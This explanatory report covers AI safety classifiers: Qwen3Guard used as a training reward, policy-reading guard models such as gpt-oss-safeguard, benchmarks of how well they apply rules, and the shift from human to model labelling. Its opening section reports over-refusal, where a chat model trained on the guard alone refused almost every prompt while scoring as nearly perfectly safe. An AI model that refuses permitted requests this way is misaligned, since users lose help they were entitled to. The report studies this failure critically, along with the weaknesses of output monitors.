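The Qwen Team then used Qwen3Guard's labels to train Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, on prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. In the first version, the reward was 1 if the guard labeled both the model's reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise, including when it labeled either one controversial.

A second version combined the guard with a model that scores helpfulness. An unsafe answer earned at most −10, a refusal earned at most −5, and any other answer earned its helpfulness score. If that score was 2, a useful, harmless answer earned the most, and a refusal still earned more than an unsafe answer. Under the first reward, a refusal and a useful, harmless answer both earned 1, and refusing carried less risk.

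To avoid grading the model with the guard that had trained it, the team used two other judges, WildGuard and the much larger Qwen3-235B. These are the results without step-by-step reasoning:

| Measure | Before training | Guard's verdict only | Guard and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, according to WildGuard | 64.7% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | 47.5% | 99.7% | 86.5% |
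| Refusals | 12.9% | 96.6% | 5.3% |
| Wins on a general chat test | 9.5% | 8.5% | 10.7% |

The model trained on the guard's verdict alone refused almost everything, and its safety scores were nearly perfect. A developer who looked only at those scores would have chosen it. Its results on mathematics, programming and science questions barely changed, so those tests wouldn't have exposed the excessive refusals either.

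The combined reward worked much better, but it differed from the other reward in more than one way. It gave more weight to helpfulness, and its formula penalises unsafe text but apparently not controversial text, which would also make it more lenient. The test set contained 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, and the team doesn't say which of them the 5.3% refusal rate covers, so we can't tell from it how often the model refused harmless prompts.

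The two judges also differ by nearly 12 points on the final model, which is as large as the gains reported for many safety methods. The stricter judge is not fully independent, because an earlier version of Qwen3-235B helped label Qwen3Guard's training data.

### Giving the model the policy

A conventional classifier is trained on examples that people labelled under some policy, but not on the policy itself. It infers the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common, so if the rules change, someone has to relabel the examples and retrain the classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, that take a developer's policy as input along with each text. They reason through the policy before classifying the text, and the developer can inspect the reasoning.

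A written policy can be changed with a few minutes of editing. A GitHub project could decide that calling an image "beyond horrid" is acceptable criticism, add a sentence to its policy and relabel old comments the same day. A gaming forum could look for posts about cheating without first collecting thousands of examples. Moderators can also run two drafts of a policy over the same posts and compare what each would remove, which is a quick way to find rules that cover more than intended.

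This is prescriptive labelling with a model in place of the annotators, and it makes the policy's author responsible for much that used to depend on them. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends defining the key terms and giving four to six short examples close to the boundary, both allowed and forbidden. It also recommends stating which rule takes precedence when two conflict and avoiding words such as "generally" and "usually". Human moderators can interpret "usually", but the guide warns that it leads to false alarms.

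The models can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but early tests suggested that 400 to 600 tokens, perhaps a page of text, work best. To stay within that length, a platform with guidelines as long as Facebook's would have to leave out most of its exceptions or divide its rules among several policies. Adding policies to the same prompt slightly reduces accuracy.

OpenAI developed the approach internally with a model called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. Checking text this way takes a lot of computing power, up to 16% of the total in some recent launches, so OpenAI often has a small conventional classifier pick out the relevant text first. Any text the classifier misses never reaches the model that applies the policy.

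### Accuracy on unfamiliar rules

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal test in which a model reads several policies at once and must label a text correctly under all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did this for 46.3% of texts, Safety Reasoner for 52.2% and the general-purpose GPT-5 for 43.2%. These figures are low partly because one wrong label counts as a failure for the whole text. If there were ten policies and errors were independent, a model would need to be right about 93% of the time on each to reach 46%. On two public datasets with one verdict per text, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model had F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3%. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

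*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of whether models can apply unfamiliar rules. It has 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The first policy has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, such as a rule that waives another when the user is facing a deadline. The third rewrites everything in invented terms, so a model can't rely on what it has already learned about safety.

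A model has to list exactly the rules that the chatbot broke, usually five to seven of them. The table shows how often each did so:

| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

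The last row suggests that gpt-oss-safeguard can apply most exceptions correctly when someone has already picked out the passages relevant to each rule. It fails mainly when it has to find and combine those passages itself. Judging one rule at a time is therefore more accurate, but a long policy then requires around 30 separate verdicts on every conversation.

Even the best models made simple mistakes. GPT-5.5 sometimes judged that the chatbot had endorsed a forbidden claim when it had only quoted or denied it. Toxicity classifiers make a similar mistake with news reports that quote hateful remarks.

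Some of the apparent errors may come from mistakes in the reference labels. Language models wrote the conversations and the policies, and three models decided by majority vote which rules were broken. Human experts who reviewed a sample agreed with these labels more than 90% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues removed the disputed cases. But if 2% of the remaining labels were wrong, independently of one another, a perfect labeller would match every label for only about 72% of the simplest policies and 51% of the longest. The ranking of the models and the steep drop between levels are more reliable than the percentages themselves.

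A model can also give the right verdict without using the policy. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested this by taking conversations that broke a rule and deleting only that rule, which made the conversations acceptable. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model that *DynaGuard* (2025) introduced for user-written policies, changed its verdict to "safe" in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general-purpose model, did so in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. Qwen3-4B missed many violations even with the full policy, so its 64% may partly reflect a tendency to answer "safe". DynaGuard-8B, by contrast, evidently often flags what it learned to treat as harmful in training, regardless of the policy. Changing only the order of the rules lowered its accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

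If a policy author relaxes a rule and the model still flags the same posts, the new rule may therefore be badly written, or the model's output may depend little on the rule. Deleting the rule, as Li and colleagues did, is a quick way to find out which.

Guard models that read a policy still seem to do better than those with a fixed one when the task is unusual. *SafePro* (2026) tested guard models on requests for harmful professional work, and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model beat Qwen3Guard by a large margin. General-purpose models did better than either when instructed to act as safety judges.

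### From contract workers to model labellers

Somebody has to read harmful text before a classifier can learn from it. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had paid Sama, an outsourcing company, to have workers in Kenya label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI wanted the labels to train a classifier to catch such text in ChatGPT's answers and in future training data. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, although OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour. Several told Time that the work had scarred them mentally. Sama ended its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early.

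Working conditions varied between projects. Dai and colleagues report that their crowdworkers earned an average of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, about two to two and a half times the local average, worked eight-hour days and had regular meetings to relieve stress. Meta used its own staff for Llama Guard. Sama's workers, BeaverTails' graduates and Meta's specialists must have differed considerably in what they found harmful, but researchers can rarely check this from a finished dataset.

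By 2025, models were producing many of the labels. Several Qwen models labelled most of Qwen3Guard's unlabelled training examples by vote, and SafeLM's harm tags started from GPT-4o-mini's scores. Using models reduces the amount of unpleasant text people have to read and makes it practical to redo the labels whenever a definition changes.

The models agree with people much more on some kinds of text than on others. The Qwen Team reports an F1 above 0.9 between its models' combined safety labels and a small set of human ones, and the experts who checked SafePyramid's labels agreed at a similar rate. Those figures look far better than the kappa of 0.54 that Reiter, Kern and colleagues found between models and the human majority for offensive tweets, but part of the gap is due to the statistics, since only kappa corrects for chance agreement.

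The rest probably comes from the examples. The Qwen Team had models write many of its prompts around keywords such as "TNT", and paired questions about making a bomb with questions about making a cake. People and models would both get nearly all of those right. Tweets contain sarcasm, reclaimed slurs and quarrels between friends, and people disagree with one another about those too. Ji and colleagues noticed a similar pattern. GPT-4, their own classifier and human annotators agreed well on answers from mostly safe chatbots, and less well on answers from chatbots that often caused harm.

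High agreement on synthetic examples is thus a poor guide to how a model will label real conversations. A developer could get a better estimate by having people label a few hundred texts from the service, with extra borderline texts included, and reporting agreement on the borderline texts separately. The labelers should read the policy first and shouldn't see the model's labels before giving their own.
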